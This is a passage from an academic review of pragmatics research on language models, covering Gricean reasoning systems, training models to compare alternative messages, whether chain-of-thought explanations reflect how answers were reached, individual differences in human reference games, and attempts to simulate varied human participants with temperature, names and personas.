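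The most ambitious system was built for the 120 implicature questions answered by 285 people. It prompts a language model to judge whether a remark breaks each of Grice's maxims, then selects the most plausible violation. Based on that violation, the model generates four things the speaker might have meant. It then matches each one to an answer option, and the option matched most often becomes the answer. In one story, someone asks Betsy how Alex's performance went, and she replies, "Alex sang a song." Betsy says too little, so the expected reading is that the performance was dull.

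Averaged over three language models and two sets of questions, the odds of a right answer were about 2.1 times as high with this system as with a single prompt. But when Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke ran it without any maxims, so that the model just suggested meanings, the odds were still about 1.8 times as high. They were about 1.7 times as high with irrelevant principles, such as "the answer is relevant to building a house". Most of the benefit evidently came from having the model suggest several meanings before choosing, and little of it from Grice's maxims.

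The researchers compared the systems with people by calculating how probable each system made the observed split of people's answers between target, competitor and distractor in each condition. The full system did better than a single prompt with GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, but not with GPT-4o, and it is not clear that the maxims produced this advantage. With GPT-3.5, the probability that the maxims improved the fit over the version without them was 88 per cent, which is suggestive but not strong evidence. With GPT-4o, the maxims clearly improved the fit, but only to the level of a single prompt. With Llama, they made no clear difference.

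The language models seemed better at suggesting what a remark meant than at judging whether it broke a maxim. GPT-3.5 judged that almost every remark broke almost every type of maxim, whereas people usually saw no violation. In a rating study with 108 people, its suggested meanings scored about as high as the intended meanings written by the researchers. But participants also rated the literal readings fairly highly, and preferred them to the model's suggestions for remarks that said too much. Also, 83 per cent of the participants failed the attention check, although excluding them left the pattern much the same.

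The authors warn that a system can match people's answers while some of its steps are unreliable or unlike anything people do, and this system is an example. With GPT-4o, it was more accurate than people on the authors' own questions, but the step that makes it Gricean was the weakest in their tests with GPT-3.5.

### Training a model to consider what was left unsaid

*PragReST* (2026) trains a language model to reason about alternatives. The model writes short scenarios with questions about implied meaning and filters out the poor ones. It then answers the rest under instructions to consider what the speaker would probably have said to convey a particular meaning. If the speaker said something else, the model should conclude that a different meaning is more likely. The researchers keep the answers that the model judges correct and fine-tune it to produce the same kind of reasoning without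 the instructions. Reinforcement learning then rewards correct answers in the right format.

To isolate the effect of the alternatives, the researchers trained another version in the same way but with general instructions to consider context and intention. The table gives Qwen3-14B's accuracy, in per cent, on three tests: the multiple-choice questions from Hu, Floyd and colleagues, the indirect answers from Ruis and colleagues, and a set on metonymy, the use of a word for something associated with it, such as "the White House" for the US administration.

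| | Multiple choice | Indirect answers | Metonymy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 81.7 | 82.7 | 71.8 | 78.7 |
| Trained with general instructions | 84.6 | 84.3 | 76.2 | 81.7 |
| Trained to compare alternatives | 85.8 | 86.5 | 80.3 | 84.2 |
| People | 86.4 | 86.2 | 80.0 | 84.2 |

More than half of the 5.5-point gain came without the comparison of alternatives. The remaining 2.5 points are uncertain. Standard errors on the individual tests range from 1.4 to 2.8 points, and the largest difference is on metonymy, where the listener least obviously needs to consider what else the speaker could have said. On indirect answers, the average over three training runs was 85.1 per cent, only 0.8 points above the version trained with general instructions.

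The researchers used GPT-4.1-mini to score how much each reasoning trace compared what the speaker said with what they could have said, and to sort the mistakes on the multiple-choice questions into five types. Missed intentions fell from 40 to 22 and overly literal readings from 30 to 15, but unsupported inferences did not become rarer. Mistakes fell most in the types where comparisons had increased most. This is weak evidence that the comparisons caused the improvement, because there were only five types and the training had taught the models to write such comparisons.

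In a test by Kou and colleagues, the 8-billion-parameter PragReST model still usually took "some" literally, despite training designed to make it consider what else the speaker could have said. With full thinking, it read "some" as "not all" 19.2 per cent of the time and "or" as "not both" 21.2 per cent. Qwen3-8B without this training made these readings much less often with full thinking (0.0 and 1.0 per cent) but more often without thinking (29.5 and 37.4 per cent).

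### Does a correct explanation show how the model got there?

A model might write that the speaker would have said "all" if all the guests had arrived, and then answer "not all". It may have reached the answer this way. A chain of thought can influence the answer because it comes first, unlike an explanation that the model gives afterwards. In experiments by Kou and colleagues, cutting the chain of thought short or changing its first sentence changed the answers, which confirms that it influences them.

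But evidence that the text affects a model's answers doesn't show that the stated reason does. In the number-word study, the most helpful example omitted the speaker's goals. In SAGE, principles about building a house worked nearly as well as no principles, and both beat a single prompt. A researcher who had tested only the full version in either study could have credited the improvement to pragmatic reasoning.

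Training can also make good explanations accompany right answers. PragReST kept a reasoning trace for fine-tuning if the final answer was correct, and its reinforcement learning rewarded the answer and its format. Neither stage checked whether the explanation had led to the answer. A model trained this way could learn to write a standard explanation while getting the answer some other way.

Models also draw many of these inferences without writing out any reasoning. Qwen3-8B did so for more than a third of the "some" questions with thinking switched off. Those answers may come from an association, or from a comparison of alternatives inside the network that never appears as text. Asking the model to explain its answer afterwards wouldn't show which, particularly since Song and colleagues found no evidence that models' answers about language report their own probabilities. Cutting a reasoning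 trace doesn't show which either, as Kou and colleagues acknowledge, because it changes the text without reading the model's internal state.

A more direct test would be to edit only the stated reason. An experimenter could take a trace in which the model writes that the speaker could have said "circle", replace that with a statement that the rules forbid the word, and let the model continue. If the answer depends on the stated reason, the model should become less likely to choose the square. If the answer stays the same, the explanation probably didn't produce it, even if the explanation was correct.

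We should be equally cautious about people's explanations. In the SAGE study, participants generally chose the implied meaning, but other people asked about the same kinds of remarks usually saw no broken maxim. People can also succeed in reference games without using the reasoning the theory predicts.

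## How people differ from one another in reference games

Most of the human results compared so far are averages over many people. If listeners choose the target 57 per cent of the time, each of them may lean slightly towards it, or a few may always choose it while the rest guess. Psychologists tell these cases apart by giving every participant many trials of two kinds, one requiring more reasoning than the other.

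### Simple and complex trials

In *Sources of individual variability in a pragmatic reference game*, Mayn and Demberg (2026) showed people three coloured shapes and a message from a supposed earlier player. That player could send only "red", "green", "circle" or "triangle", so there was no message for blue or square. The table gives one trial of each kind, both with the message "red".

| | Target | Competitor | Distractor |
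|---|---|---|---|
| Simple trial | red square | red triangle | blue circle |
| Complex trial | red circle | red triangle | blue circle |

The red triangle is the competitor in both trials because the speaker could have identified it with "triangle". How listeners use this to infer the target depends on what they assume about the speaker. Franke and Degen distinguish three types of listener. The calculations below assume that all objects are equally likely to be the target before the listener receives the message.

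A literal listener asks only which objects are red. Two are, so each gets a probability of 1/2 in both trials.

An exhaustive listener assumes that the speaker picks at random among the true messages. In the simple trial, this speaker always sends "red" for the red square, which has no other true message, but only half the time for the red triangle, which has two. Dividing 1 and 1/2 by their sum gives the listener's probabilities, 2/3 for the square and 1/3 for the triangle. In the complex trial, the red circle also has two true messages, so the speaker sends "red" half the time for either object. The listener then goes back to giving each object a probability of 1/2.

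A Gricean listener imagines a speaker who prefers informative messages. The complex trial has the same structure as the game with the blue square, so at α = 1 the listener again gives the target a probability of 3/5. In the simple trial, this speaker would send "red" for the red triangle only a third of the time, because "triangle" is more informative, but would always send "red" for the red square. The listener who hears "red" therefore gives the square a probability of 1/(1 + 1/3) = 3/4.

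| Listener | Target, simple trial | Target, complex trial |
|---|---|---|
| Literal (level 0) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Exhaustive (level 1) | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Gricean (level 2) | 3/4 | 3/5 |

Someone who always picks the more probable object would choose the target whenever the table gives it a probability above 1/2, and would have to guess elsewhere. An ideal exhaustive listener therefore scores 100 per cent on simple trials and about 50 per cent on complex ones.

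### Three kinds of listener in one experiment

Franke and Degen used pictures of monsters and robots wearing hats or scarves. They recruited 60 people, left out the 15 per cent who made the most errors, and analysed the other 51. Each person played 66 trials as the listener, of which 12 were simple, 12 were complex and the rest were fillers. People chose the target in 77 per cent of simple trials and 57 per cent of complex ones.

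Few individuals were close to those averages. *The Role of Reinforcement Learning in Pragmatic Reasoning Tasks* (Duff, Mayn and Demberg, 2026) describes the participants as fairly consistent. On each kind of trial, a person either split their choices about evenly between target and competitor or chose the target at least three-quarters of the time.

Franke and Degen then compared two statistical models of the population. In the uniform model, everyone is a Gricean listener with the same degree of rationality. In the mixed model, each person is one of the three types throughout, with estimated shares of 30 per cent literal, 56 per cent exhaustive and 14 per cent Gricean. The comparison overwhelmingly favoured the mixed model, even after accounting for its greater flexibility. When the uniform model was relaxed to allow 5 per cent of people to be of other types, the data still favoured the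 mixed model by a factor of about 36 billion.

The uniform model had nevertheless matched the average choices almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.997. A mixed population can produce the same average as a uniform one. On complex trials, a Gricean listener with α = 0.7 chooses the target with probability 0.57. If 14 per cent of people always choose the target and the other 86 per cent choose it half the time, the average is 0.14 + 0.43, which is also 0.57.

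Letting α vary from person to person would not enable the uniform model to explain these differences. With a flat prior, a Gricean listener with α high enough to choose the target on 95 per cent of simple trials would also choose it on about 90 per cent of complex ones. Exhaustive listeners score roughly 95 per cent on simple trials and 50 per cent on complex ones, and no value of α produces that pattern.

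Speakers differed from one another much less than listeners did. In a companion experiment with 50 people, an estimated 84 per cent were Gricean speakers, who choose informative messages with a literal listener in mind. The data slightly favoured a population with 95 per cent Gricean speakers over the fully flexible mixture. A simulation of human participants should therefore show more variety among listeners than among speakers.

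### Right answers for other reasons

Sorting people by their choices works only if they made those choices using the reasoning the model describes. In *High Performance on a Pragmatic Task*, Mayn and Demberg (2023) repeated the experiment with the monsters and then asked participants to explain their answers to one simple and one complex trial. For 27.5 per cent of the correct answers to the simple trial, participants gave a reason other than guessing or considering what else the speaker could have said. Most of these people had chosen the picture that looked most like the message. In one trial, for example, the target was a robot whose hat faced the same way as the hat in the message, so participants could choose correctly by resemblance alone.

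Three further experiments showed how much the pictures mattered. In the repeat of the original game, the estimated odds of choosing the target were about 8.7 times as high on simple trials as on complex ones. When Mayn and Demberg changed which features had a message but kept the logic of every trial the same, the ratio fell to about 1.6. In another version, they allowed messages for all six features, so reasoning about the speaker no longer favoured the target on the formerly simple trials. The odds of choosing it were still about three times as high on those trials as on complex ones.

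Coloured shapes largely solved the problem. Only one participant mentioned resemblance, and people's explanations agreed much better with the type their choices suggested. The 2026 study therefore used the shapes, with a much larger sample of 254 people. Participants chose the target in 72 per cent of simple trials and 62 per cent of complex ones. A clustering method that was given no information about the three types still found three groups that roughly resembled them.

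| | Franke and Degen, monsters | Mayn and Demberg, shapes |
|---|---|---|
| People | 51 | 254 |
| Literal | 30% | 34% |
| Exhaustive | 56% | 26% |
| Gricean | 14% | 40% |

The exhaustive group was half as large in the later study. Some people in the earlier study's group may have been literal listeners whom the pictures helped on simple trials. The two studies also classified people differently, so the shares are not strictly comparable. Still, a researcher who wants a simulation to reproduce the human mixture has to specify which pictures that mixture is for.

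The explanations fit the exhaustive group worst. Of the 48 people in that group with classifiable explanations, only 21 reported reasoning on the simple trial and guessing on the complex one. Thirteen said they guessed on both, so their good scores on simple trials were probably luck. Fourteen described correct reasoning on both, perhaps because they worked out the complex trials late in the experiment.

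There is also direct evidence that people do not reason as the exhaustive model describes. Mayn, Duff and colleagues (2025), in *People do not engage in ad-hoc reasoning about alternative messages*, told participants that a simple computer program had picked each message at random from the true ones. An exhaustive listener assumes this kind of speaker, for whom the correct probability of the target in a simple trial is 2/3. Only one of the 79 people in the analysis gave this answer consistently in the first half of the experiment. In every group, at least 65 per cent split 100 points about equally between the two matching objects. Having participants first list all the true messages for each object did not help, although their lists were almost perfect.

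People who solve only the simple trials mostly say that the speaker would have sent a different message for the competitor, which is Gricean reasoning. They seem unable or unwilling to extend this reasoning to complex trials, where they must also notice that "circle" fits the distractor. "Exhaustive" therefore describes a pattern of choices, and a language model that produced this pattern could be human-like without calculating anything about a random speaker.

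The cleaned data also leave out some real human behaviour. In the 2026 study, 23 people who had passed the accuracy check thought that the speaker could not refer to an object if one of its features had no message. Another 15 took "red" to mean the only object that was not red. Mayn and Demberg reasonably excluded these 38 people, who were in effect playing a different game. But the group made up 13 per cent of those who had passed the check, so a simulation that leaves such people out should be expected to match only the cleaned data.

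### Who reasons about the speaker?

Mayn and Demberg gave participants six further tests, two for each of three abilities, to find out which traits are associated with pragmatic choices. Participants took the tests in two sessions a week apart, and 167 people remained for this analysis after exclusions and dropouts.

- For logical reasoning, people completed visual patterns (Raven's Matrices) and answered trick questions with a tempting wrong answer, such as which place you are in after overtaking the runner in second.
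- For Theory of Mind, the ability to work out what others think and feel, they answered questions about the characters in a Hemingway story and identified emotions from photographs of eyes.
- For working memory, they repeated digits backwards and remembered letters while checking sums.

People with better logical reasoning or better Theory of Mind chose the target more often, and each effect remained after the analysis accounted for the other. Logical reasoning mattered more on simple trials than on complex ones, possibly because the complex trials were too hard even for some good reasoners.

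The study found no evidence for an effect of working memory, but it did not rule one out. The regression estimate was 0.06, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.10 to 0.22, so the data are compatible with no effect or with one as large as the estimate for logical reasoning, which was 0.22.

All these links are weak, so general reasoning ability is a poor predictor of whether someone will reason about the speaker in the game. The strongest correlation for any single test was 0.33, between Raven's Matrices and the game's simple trials, which corresponds to 11 per cent of the variation in scores.

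### Learning from strategies that fail

Solving visual patterns doesn't require reasoning about a speaker, so its link with performance in the game needs an explanation. Duff and colleagues propose that people differ in how they respond when a strategy for answering fails. They built a simulation in ACT-R, a framework that models thinking as a sequence of small timed steps.

Each simulated person begins a trial with the literal strategy, which looks for objects that match the message and takes about a second. If two objects match, the strategy fails and its estimated value drops. The simulated person then tries whichever strategy has the highest value, which may still be the literal one. A slower strategy accepts a matching object only if no other message fits it, and solves simple trials. The slowest accepts a matching object only if no other message would single it out, and solves both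 kinds of trial. The two slower strategies each take three to four seconds. A simulated person who runs out of patience guesses.

Simulated people differ only in how sharply a failure lowers the value of a strategy and how long they persist before guessing. Someone who persists and quickly drops failing strategies will discover better ones, while someone who does neither will look like a literal listener. On this account, the types are not fixed levels of ability, because a person who guesses throughout might be capable of Gricean reasoning but never have found it worth the effort in this game.

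The simulation predicted the choices of Mayn and Demberg's participants better than a mixture of three fixed RSA types did. But it overstated their learning on simple trials, where the simulated participants improved from 71 to 88 per cent while the real ones stayed at about 70 per cent throughout.

Duff and colleagues then tested the idea on 149 new participants, who were told after every trial whether they had been right. With this feedback, people did improve, from 63 to 74 per cent on simple trials and from 56 to 59 per cent on complex ones. To measure persistence, the researchers gave them anagrams, some of them unsolvable, and compared how long they spent on the unsolvable ones before giving up with how long they needed for easy ones. People who persisted longer with the unsolvable anagrams also chose the target more often in the game.

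The evidence for the other half of the theory, learning from failure, is weaker. People who learnt more from failure in a separate task tended to choose the target more often, but the interval for that effect included zero. More than 40 per cent of participants never reached the learning goal in that task, so the measure may have been poor. Theory of Mind also showed only a trend this time. Scores on Raven's Matrices still helped to predict choices after the analysis accounted for persistence and learning from failure, so these two cannot fully explain the link between Raven's scores and choices.

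The result for persistence could simply reflect how seriously people take paid online studies, since those who take them seriously might both keep trying longer at anagrams and think harder about messages. An experiment that raised some people's persistence, for example by paying for correct answers, would be a better test than a correlation.

The same account may apply to sentences. In *Modeling individual and item differences in atypicality inferences with ACT-R*, Liu and Demberg (2026) adapted the simulation to remarks that state the obvious. If David says that Mary went to a restaurant and adds "She ate there!", a listener may conclude that Mary doesn't usually eat at restaurants. In an earlier experiment with 193 people, half of the clear answers showed this inference, and people with higher scores on Raven's Matrices drew it more often. Liu and Demberg set each simulated person's persistence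 from the real person's Raven's score, and this kind of model better predicted who would draw the inference.

In their data, the share of participants who drew the inference ranged from 15 per cent for one story to 71 per cent for another. Each person read only six of the 24 stories, so some may have looked more pragmatic because they got easier ones. Simulated participants would need to read the same stories as the real ones for their variation to be comparable.

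### Four tests for simulated participants

Suppose a researcher runs a language model many times and treats each run as one person who plays 12 simple trials. The table compares three imaginary human populations that the runs might have to match. Each population chooses the target 72.5 per cent of the time on average, or 8.7 times out of 12.

| Population | Standard deviation | 6 or fewer targets | 8 or 9 targets | All 12 |
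|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has a rate of 0.725 | 1.5 | 8% | 47% | 2% |
| Half have a rate of 0.50, half 0.95 | 3.0 | 31% | 10% | 27% |
| Rates spread smoothly from 0 to 1 | 3.0 | 23% | 20% | 21% |

In the uniform population, people's totals differ only by luck, and the standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{12 \times 0.725 \times 0.275} \approx 1.5$$

In the split population, the two halves expect 6 and 11.4 targets, each 2.7 away from the overall average. Squaring 2.7 gives a variance of 7.29 for the real difference between people. Luck adds the average of 12 × 0.50 × 0.50 and 12 × 0.95 × 0.05, which is about 1.79:

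$$\sqrt{7.29 + 1.79} \approx 3.0$$

The amount of variation is therefore the obvious thing to check, and Mayn and Demberg's data show how much people vary. On simple trials, the standard deviation of people's target rates was 0.27, about twice the 0.13 that luck alone would give. On complex trials it was 0.21, against 0.14 from luck. Nine other trials had two identical objects and serve as a control, because no one could be better at them than anyone else. The standard deviation there was 0.17, the same as luck alone would give. If a model's runs answer each question independently from the same probabilities, their totals vary only by luck, so a model with the same average as people can't match the human standard deviation on simple trials.

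The shape of the distribution has to be tested separately, because the split and smooth populations have the same standard deviation. They differ in the middle, where only 10 per cent of the split population choose 8 or 9 targets, compared with 20 per cent of the smooth one. Real people are hard to place between these two. Franke and Degen's participants formed fairly clear groups, whereas Mayn and Demberg's were more graded, although a model with three groups still fitted them better than a model with one or two. Luck also blurs real groups, since someone who always guesses will still choose at least 9 targets out of 12 about 7 per cent of the time. In Duff and colleagues' experiment, many people did badly on both kinds of trial and a smaller group did well on both, with a wider gap between them than in the simulation.

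A simulation could pass both tests on each kind of trial and still combine the results wrongly within a run, for instance if some runs solve complex trials but guess on simple ones. Detecting this requires checking how consistent each participant is across trials. In the split population, people's totals on the first six trials would correlate with their totals on the last six at about 0.67, compared with zero in the uniform population. In Mayn and Demberg's data, 70 per cent of participants did at least as well on simple trials as on complex ones, as expected if people fall into the three types.

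Repeating a question is another way to measure consistency. Across the four experiments of 2023, 78 of the 88 people who explained a simple trial correctly had also chosen the target when they first saw it. Of the 53 who said they had guessed, 21 changed their answer. On complex trials, 27 of the 90 who said they had guessed changed theirs, well below the half that coin tosses would produce, so even people who think they are guessing have stable preferences of some kind. A single answer per person, as in Frank and Goodman's study, can't reveal stable differences because there is no second answer to compare it with.

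The last test is whether differences between simulated participants correlate with the same traits as they do in people. A researcher would have to give the simulated participants the reasoning and Theory of Mind tests too, or assign them these traits and measure how far their choices shift. The effects would have to match the human ones in size as well as direction. Duff and colleagues' own simulated people showed stronger effects of persistence and of learning from failure than the real participants did. If every run with a high reasoning score solved every trial, and every run with a low score guessed, the correlation would be far stronger than the 0.33 found in people.

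## Simulating different participants with temperature, names and personas

Researchers who want many simulated participants usually start with one model and vary its runs. They commonly rely on temperature, put a different name in each prompt, or write persona prompts, which tell the model to answer as a described person would. If this worked well enough, a few hundred model runs could replace a few hundred people at a much lower cost.

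The argument for replacing human participants with simulated ones has four premises: the answers vary enough, their distribution has the right shape, they are consistent within a run, and they fit the described traits. Most of the evidence comes from outside pragmatics, and no one seems to have tested all four in a reference game.

### What temperature can do

When a model answers each trial in a separate request, with the same prompt and temperature, its runs differ only by chance. The standard deviation of the runs' target rates over 12 trials is largest when the model chooses the target half the time, and it is then only √(0.25/12), or about 0.14. No temperature can therefore raise it to the human standard deviation of 0.27 on simple trials.

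A researcher could instead give each run its own temperature. This creates stable differences between runs, since a run at a low temperature chooses the model's most probable answer more often throughout. But it can't create every type of listener. Suppose that at a temperature of 1 the model chooses the target on 72.5 per cent of simple trials and 60 per cent of complex ones. At a temperature of 0.33, those figures would be 95 and 77 per cent. No temperature would produce the pattern of an exhaustive listener, which is 95 per cent on simple trials and 50 per cent on complex ones.

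The results could differ if each run's prompt included its earlier answers. A run that happened to choose the target in the first few trials might then keep choosing it. This consistency may or may not resemble how people behave.

Temperature may also add very little noise. Brousse and Radpour tried settings from 0 to 2 on some of their sentences with "even" and "only", and Llama 3.3 70B's ratings stayed almost the same. They explain that temperature has little effect when a model puts nearly all its probability on one answer. For example, if one of two answers has a probability of 0.9999 at a temperature of 1, its probability is still 0.99 at a temperature of 2. They conclude that repeated runs show noise around a single judgement, whereas people differ because they interpret the sentence differently.

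Results from outside pragmatics are more mixed. In *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026), raising the temperature made models' word associations more varied and generally less typical, but never as varied as those of 100 people. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) simulated nine laboratory experiments in operations management and found that higher temperatures brought the distribution of answers closer to the human one. That supports the first two premises for single answers, but it doesn't show that any run behaved like one person from question to question.

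Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, found problems at both low and high temperatures. They gave four models the questions from 14 behavioural studies that other researchers had already repeated with people, and collected 1,000 responses per setting. Qwen 2 7B and Mistral 7B gave usable answers for 13 of the studies at a temperature of 0.1, but for only five at 1.5, largely because they produced random text.

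Low temperatures inflated effect sizes by reducing the variation in responses. A common measure of effect size divides the difference between two groups by the standard deviation within them. A difference of 0.2 points is therefore an effect of 0.2 if the standard deviation is 1, but an effect of 4 if the standard deviation is 0.05. At the two lowest temperatures, Saynova and colleagues found 12 effects larger than 4, the largest of which was 21.6. No effect in the human studies was larger than 2.

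### Names and ages

Different prompts can give each run its own probabilities, which a shared temperature setting does not. Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023) did this in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* by changing the participant's name. Their program writes the record of an experiment up to the point where the participant responds, and the model continues it. One prompt describes a Ms. Olson judging a sentence and ends "Ms. Olson indicated that the sentence was". The researchers combined "Mr." and "Ms." with 500 surnames, 100 from each of five racial groups, to create 1,000 simulated participants.

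In one experiment, Aher and colleagues simulated the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. They used 10,000 pairs of names and measured the model's probabilities of "accept" and "reject" for every offer from $0 to $10. With OpenAI's text-davinci-002, the average acceptance rates were close to those of people. The model almost always accepted offers of $5 or more and rarely accepted $0 or $1.

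The researchers tested whether names had consistent effects, such as whether a Ms. Huang who was unusually likely to accept $2 from Mr. Wagner was also unusually likely to accept $3. Across pairs of names, the correlations were above 0.9 among offers of $1 to $4 and among offers of $6 to $9. These correlations are good evidence that a name can affect answers consistently. They are weak evidence of how much answers vary between names, because a correlation can be that high even if the names change the probabilities only slightly.

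Much of the consistency may also come from the titles. Simulated men accepted $2 from a woman about 60 per cent of the time, while simulated women accepted it from a man only about 20 per cent of the time, and the two groups hardly overlapped. The thousand names may therefore represent only a few types of participant. Human studies have repeatedly found gender differences in this game, though these have been inconsistent, so it is unclear whether such a large gap is realistic.

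Another experiment showed that giving a model different names doesn't stop it from using knowledge that most people lack. Aher and colleagues asked simulated participants general-knowledge questions, such as the melting point of aluminium. With text-davinci-003, ChatGPT and GPT-4, most of them gave the exact answer, which real people seldom know. The researchers suspect that this comes from training models to be truthful. Similarly, in reference games, a model that has worked out the target might choose it under every name, whereas a realistic sample would include people who miss the inference.

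Personas can lower a model's performance in at least some tasks. Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases*, used prompts with the words "If you were a", followed by a description such as "4-year-old". In a gambling task, the open model Vicuna-13B chose ten times between two options with different average payouts, and the prompt listed its earlier choices and winnings. Each persona played 2,000 games with each of six prompt wordings. The researchers described the choices with the formula

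$$P(\text{option 1}) = \Phi(\beta_1 V + \beta_2 U)$$

Here *V* is how much better option 1 looks so far, *U* is how much more uncertain its payout is, and Φ converts the sum into a probability. A player with a high β₁ exploits the option that looks better, and a player with a high β₂ explores the less familiar one. Between the ages of 2 and 20, older personas exploited more, explored less and won more. From 20 to 60, winnings did not change significantly with age. Both patterns match general findings about human development.

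These results support the premise about traits, at least in direction. They don't show whether simulated 7-year-olds would differ from one another as real ones do. For a given prompt wording, every simulated 7-year-old had the same description, so they could differ only because of sampling noise and random payouts. Neither Salewski and colleagues nor Aher and colleagues tested reference games.

### Pronouns, the closest test

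*Large Language Models Are Partially Primed in Pronoun Interpretation* (Lam, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) came closer to pragmatics by studying how readers decide whom a pronoun refers to. In "Ada talked with Eva. She…", people tend to think that "she" is Ada, the subject of the first sentence. When one person gives something to another, people also tend to choose the receiver. In earlier experiments by Johnson and Arnold, people adjusted these preferences after hearing many stories with the same pattern, such as pronouns that always referred to the subject.

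Lam and colleagues repeated three of these experiments with text-davinci-003, keeping the stories and procedure as close to the originals as they could. Each simulated participant first received 12 or 20 stories about a man and a woman, in which "he" or "she" could refer to only one of them. It then received more stories of this kind, mixed with 12 ambiguous stories about two men or two women. After each story, the model answered a comprehension question and a yes/no question about the pronoun. The researchers added these answers to the prompt before the next story, so the prompt included all earlier answers from the same run.

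Each run used a random temperature between 0.2 and 1.0. In the first experiment, the researchers also tried short personas with different names, genders and countries, such as "Mr. Smith is a native English speaker living in England". They simulated 24 participants in each of the first two experiments and 60 in the third, where the answers varied less and the analysis needed more data. They tested Google's FLAN-UL2 too, but could not use its results because it answered yes to every ambiguous question.

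On average, text-davinci-003 adapted to some patterns and not to others. In the first experiment, like people, it chose the subject less often if earlier pronouns had always referred to the other character. This effect was weaker and only marginally significant in the second experiment, which used stories about giving and receiving. In the third, pronouns always referred to the giver or always to the receiver. People adapted to this pattern, but the model did not, and it answered yes whenever it was asked whether the pronoun referred to the receiver.

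The table shows how much the answers varied.

| Experiment | People | Model, varied temperature | Model, personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: joint actions, subject or non-subject pattern | 0.055 | 0.024 | 0.017 |
| 2: giving and receiving, subject or non-subject pattern | 0.034 | 0.043 | not tested |
| 3: giving and receiving, giver or receiver pattern | 0.020 | 0.008 | not tested |

People's responses varied significantly more than the model's in the first and third experiments. In the second, the model's variance was slightly higher, but not significantly. The personas, which the researchers dropped after the first experiment to save money, produced no more variety than the temperatures did.

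Even the match in the second experiment doesn't show that the model had human-like individual differences. If these figures are variances between participants' averages over the 12 ambiguous stories, chance alone could produce up to 0.25/12, or about 0.021. In the first experiment, both of the model's figures are close to that limit, while the human figure is well above it. Some of the variance could also come from the design, since different participants saw different patterns. Testing for stable habits would require checking whether a run that favoured the subject in some stories also favoured it in others, but Lam and colleagues report only the overall variance.

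The personas also contained very little detail. A name and a country provide little basis for a model to interpret pronouns differently, and Lam and colleagues acknowledge that the prompts were not well designed to elicit differences in linguistic background. Their result is therefore only weak evidence that richer personas would not work.

### Newer models

Newer models do not clearly give more varied answers than older ones. In *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?*, Qiu, Brisebois and Sun (2025) compared 34 models with 106 people on word fluency, which is not a pragmatic task. People had one minute to name words beginning with F. The researchers asked every model to play each person, given that person's age, education and number of correct words. The table shows some of the results.

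| | Different words | Words that only one participant gave |
|---|---|---|
| People | 476 | 201 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 226 | 73 |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning effort | 158 | 40 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 110 | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 73 | 20 |

The lists contained almost the same total number of words, so their length doesn't explain the gap. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most varied model, with 226 different words, but turning on its thinking mode reduced this to 137. GPT-5.2 became more varied with more reasoning, using 139 different words at low effort and 158 at high effort.

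Qiu and colleagues also tried drawing each simulated participant from a randomly chosen model. The 1,000 mixtures they made this way averaged only 179 different words, and the best had 214. The models' vocabularies overlapped too much for mixing to help. For an average pair of models, about three-quarters of the words in the smaller vocabulary were also in the larger one.

A reference game has only a few possible answers, so a model doesn't need a large vocabulary to vary the way people do. The study is more relevant as a test of the method. The simulated people were still too much alike, even with details of real participants and a mixture of models from several companies.

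Wang, Chersoni and Huang (2026), in *Do LLMs Capture Embodied Cognition and Cultural Variation?*, used a task closer to a reference game, in which participants work out which object "this" or "that" refers to in English and Chinese. In one question, Ava and Irie stand at opposite ends of a table with three plates of fruit, one near each of them and one in the middle. The participant, playing Ava, says "Eat that plate of fruit" and must then identify which plates still have fruit. If "that" means the plate far from Ava, the plate near her and the middle one still have fruit.

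When the speaker said "that", 81.5 per cent of English speakers' answers followed this reading, and 18.5 per cent implied that the plate near the speaker was gone. Chinese speakers were much more divided, with 52 per cent of answers following the first reading and 44.5 per cent the second. None of the five models reproduced the Chinese split in ten runs. At most 24 per cent of a model's answers matched the first reading exactly, and at most 2 per cent matched the second.

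Instead, GPT-5.1, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3.1 and Qwen3 Max most often said that all three plates still had fruit, an answer no Chinese speaker gave to these questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro most often named only the plate near the speaker, which fits the first reading but leaves out the middle plate. The results changed little from run to run, so repeating the questions did not produce a second group of simulated participants with the other reading.

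Wang and colleagues conclude that the models show no cultural differences between the two languages. This fits Gemini well, which favoured the first reading 58 per cent of the time in English and 62 per cent in Chinese, if one also counts answers that left out the middle plate. GPT-5.1's rate fell from 54 per cent in English to 38 per cent in Chinese, but it shifted mostly towards answers that people hardly ever gave. The study used no personas, so it can't show whether a description of a Chinese or English speaker would have helped.

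### How much a persona can add

A persona can reproduce human variation only to the extent that the described traits explain it. In *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, Hu and Collier (2024) measured how much traits explain in ten datasets of people's judgements of toxicity, politeness, irony and similar qualities in texts. The people's recorded traits, such as age, gender and attitudes, explained at most 10.6 per cent of the variation in any dataset. In a survey about the 2012 US presidential election, such traits explained 72 per cent of the variation in how people voted.

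In Hu and Collier's study, models used personas well when the traits strongly predicted people's answers. On survey questions, the best 70-billion-parameter model captured 81 per cent of the variation that a regression trained on the human answers could explain. Personas helped only a little with irony, the closest of the study's tasks to pragmatic inference. The traits explained about 9 per cent of the variation in people's irony judgements, and adding them to the prompt raised the share explained by the models' predictions by about one percentage point on average. GPT-4's predictions improved, while GPT-3.5's got worse.

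Traits are weak predictors in reference games too. Suppose a persona prompt gave each run exactly the target rate that one would expect from a person's score on Raven's Matrices, which had a correlation of only 0.33 with performance on simple trials. The runs' true rates would then have a standard deviation of about 0.33 × 0.27, or 0.09. Adding the luck of 12 trials gives

$$\sqrt{0.09^2 + 0.13^2} \approx 0.16$$

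This is still far below the human figure of 0.27. Adding more traits would help, but a model could also reach 0.27 by exaggerating the effect of Raven's scores, and it would then overstate how closely the scores and the choices are related.

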